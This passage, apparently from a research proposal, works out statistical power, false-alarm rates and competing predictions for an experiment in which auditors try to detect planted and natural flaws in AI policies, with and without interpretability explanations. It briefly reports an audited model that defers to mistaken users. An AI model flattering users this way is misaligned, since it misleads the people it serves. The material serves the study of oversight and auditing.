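### How many policies the comparison needs

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between detection rates p₁ and p₂, using the usual 5% significance threshold. If each condition has its own group of flawed policies, the number needed per group is

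n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. For rates of 60% and 40%, the numerator is about 3.88 and the denominator is 0.04, so n is 97. For 45% and 40%, the denominator shrinks to 0.0025, and n rises to about 1,530.

Auditing the same policies under each condition lowers these numbers, because some flaws are easier to find than others. With only chat access, Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor found a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. If one group happened to get more of the easy flaws, its tool would look better than it was. Comparing each policy with itself removes this source of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends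 the same approach for comparing language models on a set of questions. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so the more the two conditions agree about which flaws are hard, the fewer policies researchers need. With a correlation of 0.5 between the outcomes, the numbers roughly halve:

| Detection rates | Separate groups, flawed policies per group | Same flawed policies in both conditions |
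|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 97 | 48 |
| 40% and 50% | 388 | 193 |
| 40% and 45% | about 1,530 | about 770 |

The experiment has 288 flawed policies, but they are not all independent, because policies of three sizes share each flaw. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping can make the standard error of a benchmark score look three times too small. If the benefit of an explanation has a correlation of 0.2 between sizes, the 288 policies carry as much information as 288 / (1 + 2 × 0.2) ≈ 206 independent ones, which is enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points.

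Making several comparisons also increases the chance of a false positive. *evalci* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, uses a standard correction in which the strongest of three results must pass a threshold of 1.67% instead of 5%. To keep an 80% chance of passing it, researchers would need about a third more policies.

Repeating each audit would help, because the same auditor may find a flaw on one attempt and miss it on the next. Miller gives an example with 198 questions, where collecting ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But repeats reduce only the chance variation between attempts at the same audit, so they can't replace testing a wider range of flaws.

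A statistically insignificant result would not show that explanations are useless. With 206 independent policies, the 95% interval around a measured difference of zero would extend about 7 points in each direction. Researchers should decide beforehand on the smallest benefit that would matter, as Lukassen and colleagues did, and check whether the whole interval lies below it.

The natural flaws will give a much rougher estimate. If 40 emerge and auditors had found half of them, the 95% interval for the detection rate would be about 35% to 65%.

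### What an alarm or a clean report would mean

About half the policies in the experiment are flawed, which is efficient for measuring detection but probably unlike ordinary use. Suppose that 5% of policies are flawed in practice, and that a method detects 60% of flawed policies and raises false alarms on 10% of sound ones. In 1,000 policies, it would catch 30 of the 50 flawed ones and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 30 of the 125 alarms, or 24%, would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate to 2% would raise this to 61%, even if the method detected no more flawed policies.

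The sound policies matter as much as the flawed ones because they show how often auditors raise false alarms. Even if auditors raised none on 150 independent sound policies, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the false alarm rate was below about 2%. Testing each report's prediction would remove many false alarms before they reached a developer, so researchers should record the rate before and after testing.

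Whatever the experiment shows, a policy could be flawed even if auditors find nothing in it. In the example with 10% false alarms, 875 policies would get a clean report, and 20 of them would be flawed. A clean report would therefore lower the chance of a flaw from 5% to 2.3%, assuming flaws in practice are no harder to find than those in the experiment. Two years of follow-up would not remove the doubt either. A million random episodes without a failure would show only that the failure rate was probably below three in a million, which could still mean 300 failures in 100 million uses.

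### What the four views predict

Advocates of readable policies expect auditors to do better without a separate explanation. To test this, researchers would also train a readable policy with the same flaw for each of 48 flaws in tasks whose inputs are named quantities. They would record how often auditors found the flaw and how much worse the readable policy performed.

The four views predict different results:

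| View | Expected detection | Expected change with size | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation methods scale | Real explanations beat both extra tests and sham explanations, especially for rare flaws | The advantage stays the same or grows | The advantage disappears in the largest policies, or sham explanations do as well as real ones |
| Explanations persuade without being faithful | Real and sham explanations give similar detection rates, and both raise confidence | Detection falls and false alarms rise | Real explanations clearly beat sham ones on unsuspected flaws, including natural ones, without more false alarms |
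| What matters is how much explanations add | Explanations add little for common flaws and more for rare flaws that are expensive to test for | The advantage follows the cost of testing, not size itself | The advantage has no relation to how rare a flaw is or how much testing costs |
| Policies should be readable | Auditors find more flaws in readable policies, which perform almost as well | The gap in detection widens while the loss of performance stays small | Readable policies perform much worse, or auditors miss just as many of their flaws |

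The third view is the hardest to refute because it is mainly a recommendation about how to judge methods. Its supporters could accept almost any result as long as researchers measured the benefit fairly. The table therefore uses the narrower prediction that explanations help most where testing requires a lot of resources.

Some results would support parts of several views. If real explanations beat sham ones but not extra tests, the real explanations would contain useful information about the policy but require too many resources to obtain. If real and sham explanations both beat extra tests by the same amount, the benefit would come from how explanations change the auditor's search, and a list of test ideas might work just as well and be easier to produce. An advantage for planted flaws but not for natural ones would suggest that the tools mostly detected traces of the planting.

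The predictions about size would be the hardest to test because they concern a change in the advantage, not just its existence. With 96 flaws at each size and one audit per condition, the experiment could reliably detect a change of about 18 percentage points between the smallest and largest policies. If explanations improved detection by 20 points at 1 billion parameters and 10 points at 100 billion, the experiment would probably show that they help overall but fail to detect the decline.
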